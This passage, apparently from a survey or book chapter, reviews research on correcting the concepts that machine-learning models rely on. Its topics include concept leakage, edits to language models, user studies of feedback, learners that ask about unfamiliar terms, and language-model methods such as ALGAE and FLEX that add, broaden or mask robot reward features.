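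Rounding each score to yes or no would remove this leak, since 0.95 and 0.75 both become "yes". It would also discard information about uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes" too. A network with many concepts could still encode the colour in a wrong answer to an unrelated question, for example by reporting a small sphere whenever the cube is grey. Comparing the concept layer's answers with the correct ones would detect this. A more direct test is to recolour the cube and see whether its "large cube" score changes.

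Designers can also accept that their list of concepts is incomplete and add a separate channel for everything else. The teacher can then see how much the prediction depends on the unnamed channel, and may find that her corrections affect only a small part of the decision. She can't correct that channel by name, but she has a reason to look for the missing concept. If the designers force all the information through a short list of concepts instead, the network has to either lose accuracy or leak, meaning that it encodes extra information in the named concepts.

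### Correcting concepts in language models

A correction such as "ignore the applicant's credit history" may remove only part of that factor's influence on a language model's answer. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IDEA* with three sizes of the Qwen-3 model. They changed one factor in a case, kept the others constant, and measured how much the probability the model gave changed, with and without an instruction to ignore that factor. Across three ways of asking for a probability, the instruction removed between 6 and 43 per cent of the factor's influence.

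IDEA builds a small, readable model from a language model's judgements. The language model lists factors that bear on a decision and rates how likely an outcome is for many combinations of them, using words such as "unlikely". IDEA converts these words into numbers and fits a formula in which each factor, and each pair of factors, has a weight. To exclude a factor, an expert sets its weight and the weights of all its pairs to zero. In a loan example, excluding credit history raised the probability of approval from 21.6 to 52.3 per cent.

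In a user study, expert edits corrected 38 per cent of IDEA's errors, whereas equivalent feedback in words corrected 12 per cent for a language model that reasoned step by step. Excluding a factor removes it completely from the extracted formula, by construction, but leaves the language model unchanged. If an application does not mention income, IDEA uses the language model to infer it from the rest of the application, which may include the credit history. Credit history could then affect the decision through the inferred income, even if it had been excluded. The experiment would not have detected this because it held the other factors constant.

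Other corrections change the language model itself. If developers can find the direction v that represents a concept in the model's activations, they can subtract the part of each activation h that lies along it. If v has length 1, the result is h − (h·v)v. Concept ablation fine-tuning makes this subtraction while the model trains on a new task, so the model has to learn the task without that direction. The teacher doesn't have to find and correct every example that encourages the wrong reason, but she needs a direction that matches her concept, and the same information may also be available along other directions. If "red" and "vertical" always occur together in the examples used to find v, the subtraction may remove some of both.

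*SWEET* (2026) edits a model's weights without further training. It compares the model's reasoning on maths problems with and without irrelevant information, finds where the model relies on that information, and suppresses the reliance. Across five open models and five benchmarks, the edits improved average accuracy on both the original and the altered problems, though accuracy fell for some combinations of model and benchmark. Irrelevant information in a maths problem is easy to define in advance, but a teacher's objection to a reason in medicine or lending may depend on a distinction for which no one has found a direction or weight in the model.

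### What people expect after correcting a model

Smith-Renner and colleagues ran two experiments, with 180 people each, on how explanations and feedback affect expectations. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a program had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Some saw the three most influential words, and others saw no explanation. Within each group, some could correct labels, some could name important words, and some could give no feedback. The program was about 76 per cent accurate in the first experiment and 94 per cent in the second.

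At the end of the first experiment, participants saw an email that the program had misclassified earlier, and predicted what it would do now.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Three words highlighted | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Of the people who had given feedback, 82 per cent expected the program to get the email right this time. So did 53 per cent of those who had given none, some of whom thought the program would learn from its own mistakes. The researchers had expected explanations to encourage this belief, but found no significant effect.

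The program did not change during the study. Participants who gave feedback had been told their feedback would take effect after the twentieth email, so their optimism was reasonable. When the researchers later applied the feedback, corrected labels raised the program's average accuracy from 76.5 to 83.6 per cent, and named words raised it to 86.2. Seeing an explanation made almost no difference to these gains, at least for a simple classifier and a familiar topic.

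With the less accurate program, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. With the more accurate one, people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the program less than people who neither saw an explanation nor gave feedback.

People also judge a model by the reasons it displays. In a small study by Teso and Kersting, 17 students watched a simulated classifier improve. Without explanations, 35 per cent believed it had learned the correct rule. The figure was 65 per cent when the explanations settled on the right pixels and 12 per cent when they did not, although the predictions were identical. Schramowski and colleagues found similar distrust of wrong explanations among 106 people. People would tend to trust a model with a leaking concept layer for the same reason, because its displayed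 reasons would look right.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) recommends principles from earlier work on EluciDebug, an email sorter that let users change the weight of each word directly. A system should always act on feedback, show what effect it had and make it easy to undo. The paper acknowledges that such principles can conflict, since a complete explanation may overwhelm the user, and that no general method yet satisfies them all.

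## Asking about terms the learner does not know

A teacher can correct a model's reasons only after the model has shown them. A learner can avoid some mistakes by asking what an unfamiliar term means before it acts. When Merker and colleagues' robot asked for new demonstrations, it named a feature it already had. Asking about a missing concept is harder because the learner has no name for it.

Unawareness means lacking a concept, as opposed to being uncertain about its value. A robot that has a laptop feature but can't see the far end of the desk can still estimate the probability that a laptop is there, while a robot without the feature can't, because it has no way to represent whether a laptop is present.

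### New words and familiar words in a new sense

Suppose the coffee robot can detect laptops and knows the word "laptop" for them. If its owner tells it to keep the cup away from her notebook, the word is new but the concept is not, so the robot only has to learn that "notebook" means laptop. If she mentions her drawing tablet and the robot has no feature for tablets, both the word and the concept are new. She might also say "Keep it away from the machine", meaning the laptop, when the robot knows "machine" only as a name for the coffee machine.

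The robot looks up each word in its vocabulary. It finds no entry for "notebook" or "tablet", so it can ask about them. But it finds an entry for "machine", so it keeps clear of the coffee machine and carries the cup over the laptop without detecting a problem.

A failed search helps only if the designers make use of it. BabbleLabble's parser, for example, skipped the words it did not know. The robot also can't tell from a failed search whether it lacks the concept or only the word, but it can find out from the owner's answer. If she points at her notebook and the laptop detector responds, the robot only needs a second name for laptops.

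### Learning what "store" means

*A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes a learner that asks questions whenever it gets stuck. It controls a table-top robot that can put small blocks in four places: a pantry, a stove, a table and a garbage area. The learner runs on Soar, a system for modelling human cognition, which registers an "impasse" when the program has no rule for what to do next. The researchers call their method situated interactive instruction because teacher and learner share the same scene and either can steer the conversation.

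In their main example, the teacher tells the robot to store the blue cylinder. Suppose that it already knows "blue", "cylinder" and "in", and how to move an object, but has never met the verb "store". It then goes through these steps:

1. It identifies "store" as the verb and the blue cylinder as its object, searches its memory for a matching entry, and finds none.
2. It creates an entry that links "store" to a new, empty task with a slot for whatever object the teacher names.
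3. It tries to carry out the task, but cannot work out what the scene should look like afterwards, so it asks for the goal.
4. The teacher answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed. The learner knows all these terms and adds both conditions to the entry.
5. It has no rule for reaching this goal, so it asks for an action. The teacher tells it to open the pantry. It does so, finds that it has not reached the goal, and asks again until the cylinder is in the closed pantry.
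6. It replays the episode from memory, works out why the actions achieved the goal, and saves the result as rules.

The last step is a form of the explanation-based learning that Mitchell and colleagues applied to the box and the end table. Because the cylinder filled a slot, the rules also cover other objects. If the pantry is already open, the learner doesn't open it again. It also leaves out unnecessary actions the teacher had it take, such as putting a cylinder in the pantry on the way to the garbage.

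Mohan and colleagues tested the learner in simulation on three tasks: "move", "shift" and "store". After one worked example of each, it could perform "move" and "shift" with all 16 combinations of object and place, and "store" with all four objects, from any legal starting position. The researchers also varied what the learner knew beforehand. It always asked about the task, but it asked about colours, shapes and spatial relations only when it did not already know them, so the teacher did not need to keep track of what it knew. The researchers could then use these words to teach it the rules of puzzles and games such as the Tower of Hanoi and tic-tac-toe.

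These demonstrations cover a few tasks. The learner received a suitable answer to every question, and the researchers did not compare it with human learners. The learner could represent "store" from the start, because "store" was new only as a combination of concepts that the learner already had or could build from its perceptions.

Once the learner has an entry for "store", it no longer asks what the word means. In a kitchen with a fridge, a teacher who said "Store the milk" would probably mean the fridge, but the learner would put the milk in the pantry. Its entry has a slot for the object but always uses the pantry as the place, because the original command named only an object.

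### Adding a concept to a decision model

In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) consider a learner that has to add variables to its model of the world. In their example, the learner runs a barley farm and chooses what to do each season. It knows about soil, rainfall, types of grain and fertiliser, but its model doesn't include fungus or fungicide. One year many of the crops come out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide protects against it. The learner would be unlikely to discover either just by planting more barley.

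The model is a decision network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It includes the learner's possible actions, conditions the learner can observe before acting, outcomes, and a reward that depends on some of the conditions and outcomes. When the expert uses a new term, she also says whether it refers to an action, a condition or an outcome. The learner adds a variable of that type and reconsiders what causes what.

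The learner keeps most of its earlier beliefs. Suppose it gave a probability of 80 per cent to the hypothesis that only grain and soil affect the yield. When it learns about the fungus, it moves a tenth of that probability to the hypothesis that fungus matters too, leaving 72 per cent for the old hypothesis and 8 per cent for the new one. Later harvests can change these probabilities. The learner cannot find out which past seasons had fungus, so it discards its individual records. It keeps the frequencies it estimated from them, but gives them the weight of only 20 observations.

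The expert may introduce at most one new term per message, because the number of possible causal diagrams grows extremely fast with each variable. But when she recommends a better action, a full description of the conditions might need several terms that the learner lacks. She therefore says, in effect, "In the current circumstances, it would have been better to use pesticide and no fertiliser." She means circumstances that include the number of insects and the level of local concern, but the learner interprets the phrase as covering only the soil and the rainfall, because it has no other variables for conditions.

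The learner detects the difference only if two pieces of advice conflict. Suppose the expert recommends pesticide in one season and advises against it in another, but the two seasons look identical to the learner. Because it assumes that she is always truthful and competent, it concludes that it is missing a variable and asks what differed between the seasons. She might answer that the temperature was high in one of them. Meek's learner could not tell from such a conflict whether a feature was missing or the teacher had mislabelled an example. Innes and colleagues rule out mislabelling by assuming an expert who makes no mistakes, which they acknowledge is often untrue of human teachers.

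The learner also asks questions when it cannot explain a reward. For example, if two harvests match on everything the learner thinks it values but earn different rewards, it asks what else matters to it and might learn that bad publicity does.

The researchers tested the learner on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so about two million possible states. The learner started with only two of the variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, some from its own trials and some from a simulated expert's messages. The table shows how much lower the average reward per decision would be under each learner's final policy than under the best possible policy. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The two columns show the problems on which the main learner, in the second row, did best and worst.

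| Learner | Loss on the best problem | Loss on the worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores new terms | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds new terms and keeps earlier beliefs | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Adds new terms but resets its beliefs | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all the terms from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Adding terms greatly improved the final policy, but it raised the total reward collected during learning by less than 1 per cent, even on the problem where the gain was largest. This may be partly because each message from the expert replaced a trial that could have earned a reward.

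In the barley example, the learner also reached a nearly optimal policy. In one run it never learned about weeds or infestation, and added an arrow directly from the number of insects to the yield. Leaving them out did little harm, because neither variable affected the reward directly. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, in problems with about a million states.

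All these results depend on the assumption that once the learner hears a new word, it can observe what the word refers to in every later trial. Once the neighbour mentions fungus, the learner can always see whether its barley has any. Similarly, the coffee robot would have to be able to detect laptops as soon as it heard the word "laptop". Haug and colleagues made a similar assumption about the features a teacher adds. Innes and colleagues therefore show how a learner can reorganise its decisions around a new concept that it can already measure. They don't show how it would learn to recognise fungus, or what would happen if it sometimes mistook dirt for fungus.

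### Learning to recognise glasses from general statements

Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023) address part of this gap in *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations*. They imagine a restaurant robot that has to tell brandy glasses from burgundy glasses without having been trained on either. A teacher could show it many examples, or say "Brandy glasses have short stems." Linguists call this a generic statement because it describes a kind of thing and allows exceptions.

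At the start, the learner can recognise stems and bowls fairly reliably (98 per cent accuracy on balanced tests), along with their attributes, such as "short" (86 per cent), but it has no concepts for the types of glass. The teacher shows the learner a glass and asks what it is. If the learner answers incorrectly, she corrects it. The first time it confuses two particular types, it asks how they differ.

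Suppose the learner sees a glass with a short stem, and its probabilities are 0.61 that the glass is a brandy glass and 0.62 that it is a burgundy glass. The teacher's statement about brandy glasses raises the first probability to 0.91. The second stays at 0.62 because nothing the teacher said rules out burgundy glasses with short stems.

A person would infer more from her sentence. She was answering a question about how the two types differ, so burgundy glasses presumably don't have short stems. She mentioned no other difference, so the two are probably alike in other ways. The second inference is riskier because she may have left something out. The learner drops any such inference that conflicts with a glass it has seen.

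Park and colleagues compared learners that received different amounts of help or drew different inferences. They scored the learners by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a learner ranks true examples of each type of glass above other glasses.

| What the learner uses | Three types, after 5 mistakes | Three types, after 30 mistakes | Five types, after 60 mistakes |
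|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it isn't" | 0.372 | 0.507 | 0.355 |
| The correct name as well | 0.371 | 0.529 | 0.426 |
| General statements, taken literally | 0.719 | 0.750 | 0.582 |
| The inference that the other type lacks the property | 0.727 | 0.805 | 0.681 |
| The inference that the types are otherwise alike | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.681 |

With three types of glass, a learner that used general statements did better after five mistakes than one given only names did after 30. The inference about the other type also made errors fewer and more even. The learner that took statements literally mistook brandy glasses for burgundy glasses 91 per cent of the time, but made the opposite mistake only 30 per cent of the time. With the inference, the rates fell to 24 and 19 per cent. The evidence for the last inference in the table is weak, because the results with and without it largely overlap.

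The teachers in this experiment were programs that never made mistakes, and the sentences followed a few simple patterns. The learner could use "Brandy glasses have short stems" only because it already had concepts for stems and shortness. Park and colleagues point out that a learner without the concept of a stem would have to learn it first.

### When a question is worth asking

A teacher's time has a cost, and so does a mistake. Suppose the owner says "Keep it away from my notebook" when a paper notebook and a laptop are both on the desk. The robot gives a probability of 0.7 to the paper notebook. If it completes the task correctly it earns 1, and if it protects the wrong object it loses some amount. Assume for now that her answer would settle the matter. With invented costs, the expected rewards are:

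| Cost of a question | Cost of a mistake | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.7 − 30 = −29.3 | 0 |

The robot should ask in the first case and act in the second. In the third, it should ask unless it is more than 99 per cent sure of the meaning. It may also be worth asking in the second case if the word will come up again. Over two identical tasks, acting without asking earns an average of 0.8, whereas one question followed by two successes earns 1. (This ignores anything the robot would learn from a failed first attempt.)

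The calculation is less helpful when the robot lacks a concept. If the owner answers "the thing I type on" and the robot has no feature for it, the question has taken her time without improving the robot's chance of being right. It may still alert her to the problem, so that she can carry the cup herself. The calculation also relies on the robot's own estimate of that chance. A robot whose only meaning for "machine" is the coffee machine may be 99.9 per cent sure of what its owner means, and would then act without asking even in the third case.

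Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024), in *SECURE*, developed a robot that makes this kind of comparison. In their example, a user asks it to put the two granny smith apples in a basket, but it has never learned what a granny smith is. Its object detector finds all the apples when it searches for "granny smith apple" and nothing when it searches for "granny smith" alone. The robot adds the new word to its vocabulary and gives each object a starting probability of being a granny smith, using the detector's score, or 0.5 if it has no evidence. The robot is then aware of the concept but uncertain which objects belong to it, and it can reduce that uncertainty by asking.

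The robot can attempt the task, for a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, or ask the user to show it something. Questions carry a penalty, which is larger if the user has to point at more objects or work out a longer description. The robot scores each option by a weighted sum of its expected reward and the information it would provide, and learns the two weights from experience. The score includes information because it can help with later tasks.

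The learner also uses what a response implies. If the user points at "the two granny smiths", the learner infers that the other apples aren't granny smiths. When the user stops it from picking up an apple and says "No, this is a golden delicious," it learns that the apple is a golden delicious and not a granny smith.

Rubavicius and colleagues tested a real robot arm with four arrangements of apples, in all 24 possible orders. The totals below are averages over four tasks.

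| Robot | Total reward | Cost of questions and corrections | Recognition score at the start of each task (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only from corrections | −3.70 | 7.70 | 51% |
| Also asks, but ignores what answers imply | −3.45 | 7.45 | 45% |
| Asks and uses what answers imply | 0.47 | 3.63 | 52% |

The third robot usually asked to see both granny smiths, for a penalty of 1, and then completed the task, for a reward of 1. The second tended to ask for a single granny smith and then needed several corrections after picking up the wrong fruit. The first and third robots had almost the same recognition scores, so the third robot's advantage came mainly from getting the information with a smaller penalty. Its penalties were nearly 1 per task, which suggests that it still needed help with most tasks. A longer simulated test, with 60 tasks involving blocks, gave it more time to learn. In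 that test, its recognition score was about 5 per cent better than that of the robot that ignored implications and 10 per cent better than that of the robot that didn't ask.

A teacher who decides when to speak can also give advice too often. In one of Innes and colleagues' tests, an expert who commented on almost every mistake sent up to 15 times as many messages. The learner improved faster at first but collected 30 per cent less reward overall on the best problem, and its final policy was slightly worse.

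### Whether language-model agents ask

A failed search prompted Mohan and colleagues' learner to ask about "store". A language model never has such a failure, because it breaks an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces. It has to judge for itself whether it understands well enough to continue.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement in software engineering. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of real problems in Python programs, leaving out details such as code and error messages. Six language models then tried to fix the problems. In some runs, the models could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the full report and answered only from it.

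None of the models asked anything without a prompt to interact. Prompts that required them to ask questions significantly improved every model's performance, by up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, solving 89 per cent as many problems as it did with the full reports. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 per cent of its full performance, partly because its questions did not get specific enough details.

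The models were worse at deciding whether they needed to ask. Even with encouragement, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell incomplete reports from complete ones with much accuracy (89 and 84 per cent). Changes to the prompt helped only a little. Requiring questions does not solve this problem, because an agent that asks about everything would waste the user's time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

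The shortened reports kept their technical terms, so the test is more about missing details than missing concepts. It also favours asking, because the simulated user was always available and answering took no effort. Real reports that lack information tend to include more code, error messages and references to files than the shortened ones, so a model might work out more from them without help.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) looks at ordinary conversation instead, where "grounding" means making sure that both parties understand each other, rather than linking words to perceptions. It provides 1,740 test tasks in four categories of roughly equal size. One category covers requests that need disambiguating, and another covers requests that need no grounding, so a benchmark of this kind can expose needless questions as well as missing ones. Counting clarifications in real conversations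 is harder. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label conversations automatically, and it achieved an F1 of 0.67 for clarifications on a test set containing only seven of them.

An agent that asks may still make poor use of the answer. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, models sometimes asked which files they needed to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 per cent of the problems when it obtained this information and 38 per cent when it did not. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52 per cent with the information and 55 per cent without it. It often acknowledged the user's answer and then searched the code for the same files.

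## Using language to add, broaden and remove features

A robot that learns a new word from its teacher still needs a detector or formula for what the word refers to. The teacher can supply one by demonstrating or labelling the concept, but this takes effort. More recently, researchers have had language models write the formula, so one typed sentence may be enough.

### Tracing a feature with the robot's arm

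In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use the confidence estimate β to decide when a robot needs a new feature. If a person's push gives a β below a set threshold, the robot stops using its existing features to interpret the push and asks her for "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

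The robot assumes that the feature is close to 1 at the start of each trace, falls along the way and is close to 0 at the end. It trains a small neural network φ on pairs of positions, using the probability that position s ranks above position s′:

P(s above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

Training raises this probability whenever s came earlier in the trace. If the network gives 0.9 to a position above the laptop and 0.1 to one well away from it, the probability is 0.69. If it swaps the two values, the probability is 0.31. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in one experiment, gives 741 pairs of positions. Further pairs teach the network that all traces share one starting value and one ending value.

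The robot adds the finished feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. This time it can attribute the push to the laptop.

With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely resembled the intended ones, though the network learned a complicated feature about passing between two objects only roughly. Reward functions built on learned features were also more accurate than those a network learned from full demonstrations. The researchers had to help the network by giving it only positions or only rotations, because it picked up accidental patterns when it received both.

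Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.0964). But the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot can identify the property she had in mind. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to trace an abstract feature such as comfort.

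A trace can also be ambiguous, since a hand that moves away from the laptop may also move away from the table edge. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) avoids this by letting the person move the object while the robot's motion stays the same, so the change must be due to the object.

### Labelling scenes

Traces suit features that rise and fall gradually. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, instead teach concepts that are either true or false of a scene. Their system, PRESCA, keeps a vocabulary of concepts, each with a classifier that recognises it in images. In their test, an agent in a simple version of Minecraft has to bring a ladder to a target. The user wants it to stay out of a storage area, but the agent has no classifier for "in the storage area".

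Randomly chosen scenes would rarely show the agent in the storage area, so PRESCA finds positive examples through a causal link between the new concept and a known one: the agent must be in the storage area before it can pick up the broken ladder. The agent moves at random until it gets the broken ladder. The scene just before that must be a positive example, and scenes a few steps away probably are too. The user labels these nearby scenes and some random ones, which will mostly be negative, and PRESCA trains the classifier on the labels. It then penalises the agent heavily for entering any scene that the classifier labels as positive.

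This took 303 yes-or-no labels. When the nearest known concept was two or three causal steps away, it took 381 or 382, and the user also had to mark the relevant part of 15 or 30 images. The trained agent reached the target on all ten maps without entering the storage area, whereas an agent with the original reward always entered it. A program simulated the user and made no mistakes.

Three hundred labels are a lot for one preference, but later users can refer to the concept without teaching it again. The random exploration would be a bigger obstacle outside a game. A coffee robot that could recognise only a wet laptop would have to spill coffee on several laptops, at least in simulation, to learn what "cup above the laptop" looks like.

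### Language models as a source of features

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and concluded that better-structured representations always require more effort from people. Language models can do some of this work because they have learned from text which properties people usually care about.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to select features. The method turns the robot's camera image into a list of objects and colours, and GPT-4 classifies each item as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the task is to fetch "something that holds water", GPT-4 might keep pans, bowls and containers. The method then blanks out everything else in the image, and the robot learns the task from demonstrations using only what remains.

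Blanking out distractions made learning more robust, and GPT-4's selections worked as well as those people made by hand but took much less time. However, the robot never receives the sentence, so if GPT-4 omits an obstacle, the robot cannot react to it. As safeguards, Peng and colleagues describe having a person review GPT-4's selection or having the robot learn from the original image alongside the filtered one. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) have the model first guess a person's unstated preferences from changes in her behaviour, and let it ask her when it is unsure.

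These methods select from what a robot already perceives. ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed, writes new features for a reward function. It starts with one feature, distance to the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. It learns weights for its current features from a person's demonstrations.
2. It computes the best path under those weights.
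3. It gives GPT-4o this path, a demonstrated path and a description of the scene, and asks for one feature that explains the difference.
4. It asks GPT-4o for code that computes the feature, and adds it to the set.

The method adds one feature at a time, which keeps the set small, and stops when the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. Comparing two paths narrows the search for features, because a property the paths share can't explain why one is better.

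The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time. They compared it with one model that proposed all its features at once and another that also set the weights. The test scenes were ones where the relevant object had moved since training. Scores run from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features | Model also sets weights | Random path |
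|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did very well with the laptop, but when the missing feature was distance to the person, it did no better than the model that also set the weights. The prompt listed only the laptop and the person, which made the task easier than it would be on a real desk. To decide when to stop, the program compared the two paths using the true features, which a robot in use would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead.

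### FLEX's three edits

A method that can only add features cannot correct a feature that is too narrow or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes three faults in a representation, and its method, FLEX, has an operation for each. ADD supplies features missing from an incomplete representation. MASK removes irrelevant features from an over-specified one. GENERALIZE broadens a feature that is wrongly abstracted, such as one that tracks laptops when the person cares about all electronics.

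Suppose the robot tracks the angle of the cup and the distance to a wooden bowl, because its owner once told it to stay near the bowl. She now says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes the correction to GPT-4o, along with the task, earlier corrections, the feature list and a description of the scene.

1. **ADD** asks whether the current features already cover the correction. They don't, so the model proposes "distance to laptop" and then writes Python code for it. Following an example in the prompt, the code might measure how far the robot's hand comes inside a 0.4-metre horizontal circle around the laptop, and add this up along the path.
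2. **GENERALIZE** asks for the intent behind the correction, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then asks whether any feature should cover more objects with the same relevant property. The scene description lists the laptop as "electronic", so "distance to electronic objects" replaces "distance to laptop".
3. **MASK** asks, separately for each feature, whether the robot still needs it. The angle of the cup stays and the distance to the bowl goes.

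ADD runs first so that the other two operations can also check the new feature. GENERALIZE runs before MASK so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form. After a correction about a phone, for example, running MASK before GENERALIZE might delete a laptop feature that only needed broadening.

The sentence changes only the list of features. FLEX still learns their weights from demonstrations.

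### Results in grids, on a simulated table and with people

The first test used seven scenarios on a 9 × 9 grid, covering every combination of the three edits. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove", the kettle was also hot, and the fridge was irrelevant. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can and then removes some, and with a single request for a complete new list. The scores again run from 0 to 1.

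| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | List everything, then remove | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

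The comparison favors FLEX over methods that have only one operation, because the researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own operations. The single request is a fairer comparison, since it could make any edit, but its results were erratic. All four methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might need less guidance.

In a separate test of 105 trials per operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6 per cent of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7 per cent and MASK 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections would lead to at least one wrong edit. The scores in the table are much better than this rate would suggest, probably because some wrong edits do little harm. For instance, the learner can use demonstrations to give an unneeded feature a weight near zero.

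The second test used a simulated Franka arm and sequences of five corrections. In the coffee version, the user always wants to protect electronic devices, but the objects on the table change:

| Stage | Objects on the table | Correction | Intended edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl." (a mistake) | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
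| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| 5 | Phone, no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalize the laptop to electronics |

At stage 4 the robot protects the phone only because it is avoiding the laptop, so the user has no reason to correct it. The missing concept becomes visible once the laptop is gone. The researchers tested the features from each stage on all five stages. FLEX learned the user's goal after one or two corrections and kept scoring well, so it seems to have broadened its features earlier than the planned sequence required. The other methods did worse with more corrections because they added irrelevant features and didn't broaden the useful ones.

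Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used three of the methods for five stages apiece. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on completing the task (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They also rated FLEX significantly higher on understanding their intent than the method that lists everything and then removes features (p = 0.031). The differences in ease of use were not significant.

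Participants watched a simulated robot on a screen because some of the methods compared with FLEX made the arm move erratically. The researchers set the preferences in advance and showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's. This made corrections easier to write than they would be for someone who notices that something is wrong but does not yet know what she wants. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended goals, but nobody has yet corrected a physical robot with FLEX and watched it respond.

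### From a name to a measurement

For an edit to work, the model must name the right feature, its code must measure that feature, and the robot must be able to sense the code's inputs. FLEX's experiments mainly test the first two conditions, because the software supplied every object's position and a list of its properties, including "electronic". The prompt also told the model to generalise only with listed properties. Without the laptop's position, the new code could not compute the feature, and the teaching risk would not fall.

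ALGAE came closer to real conditions in an experiment with Spot, a walking robot with an arm, which identified objects from its own camera images. ALGAE did better there than a model that set features and weights in a single step. FLEX builds on the approach to inferring intent in *GIFT* (2026). *GIFT* also assumes ready-made descriptions of objects, and warns that noisy descriptions could cause failures nobody has yet explored.

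Code can also run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. The example in FLEX's prompt averages closeness over all matching objects. In the earlier coffee example, the direct path had a closeness of 0.9 and scored −2.3, so the robot preferred the detour, which scored −1.9. If someone leaves a phone on the far side of the desk, away from both paths, the average closeness on the direct path drops to 0.45. That path then scores −1.85, and the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again. New demonstrations could correct the weight, and adding the values instead of averaging them would avoid the problem.

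The owner could test new code with a single feature trace, without reading the code. If she moves the hand away from the laptop and the number doesn't fall, the code is wrong.

### What the sentence cannot settle

FLEX handles common preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones, as the researchers acknowledge. An owner may want coffee kept away from everything her grandmother gave her, such as a vase, a radio and a tablecloth. The scene description includes no property that these objects share, and common sense would not suggest one. ALGAE has the same weakness, since it works only where the model's predictions match what the person wants.

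FLEX also does not use what a correction conveys about weights. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", nothing changes until a demonstration adjusts the weight, because the feature list already covers laptops. Adjusting the weight may not be enough, and the model would then have to rewrite the feature. In the example code, the feature is zero everywhere outside the 0.4-metre circle, so no weight can make the robot prefer a distance of 60 centimetres to one of 45.

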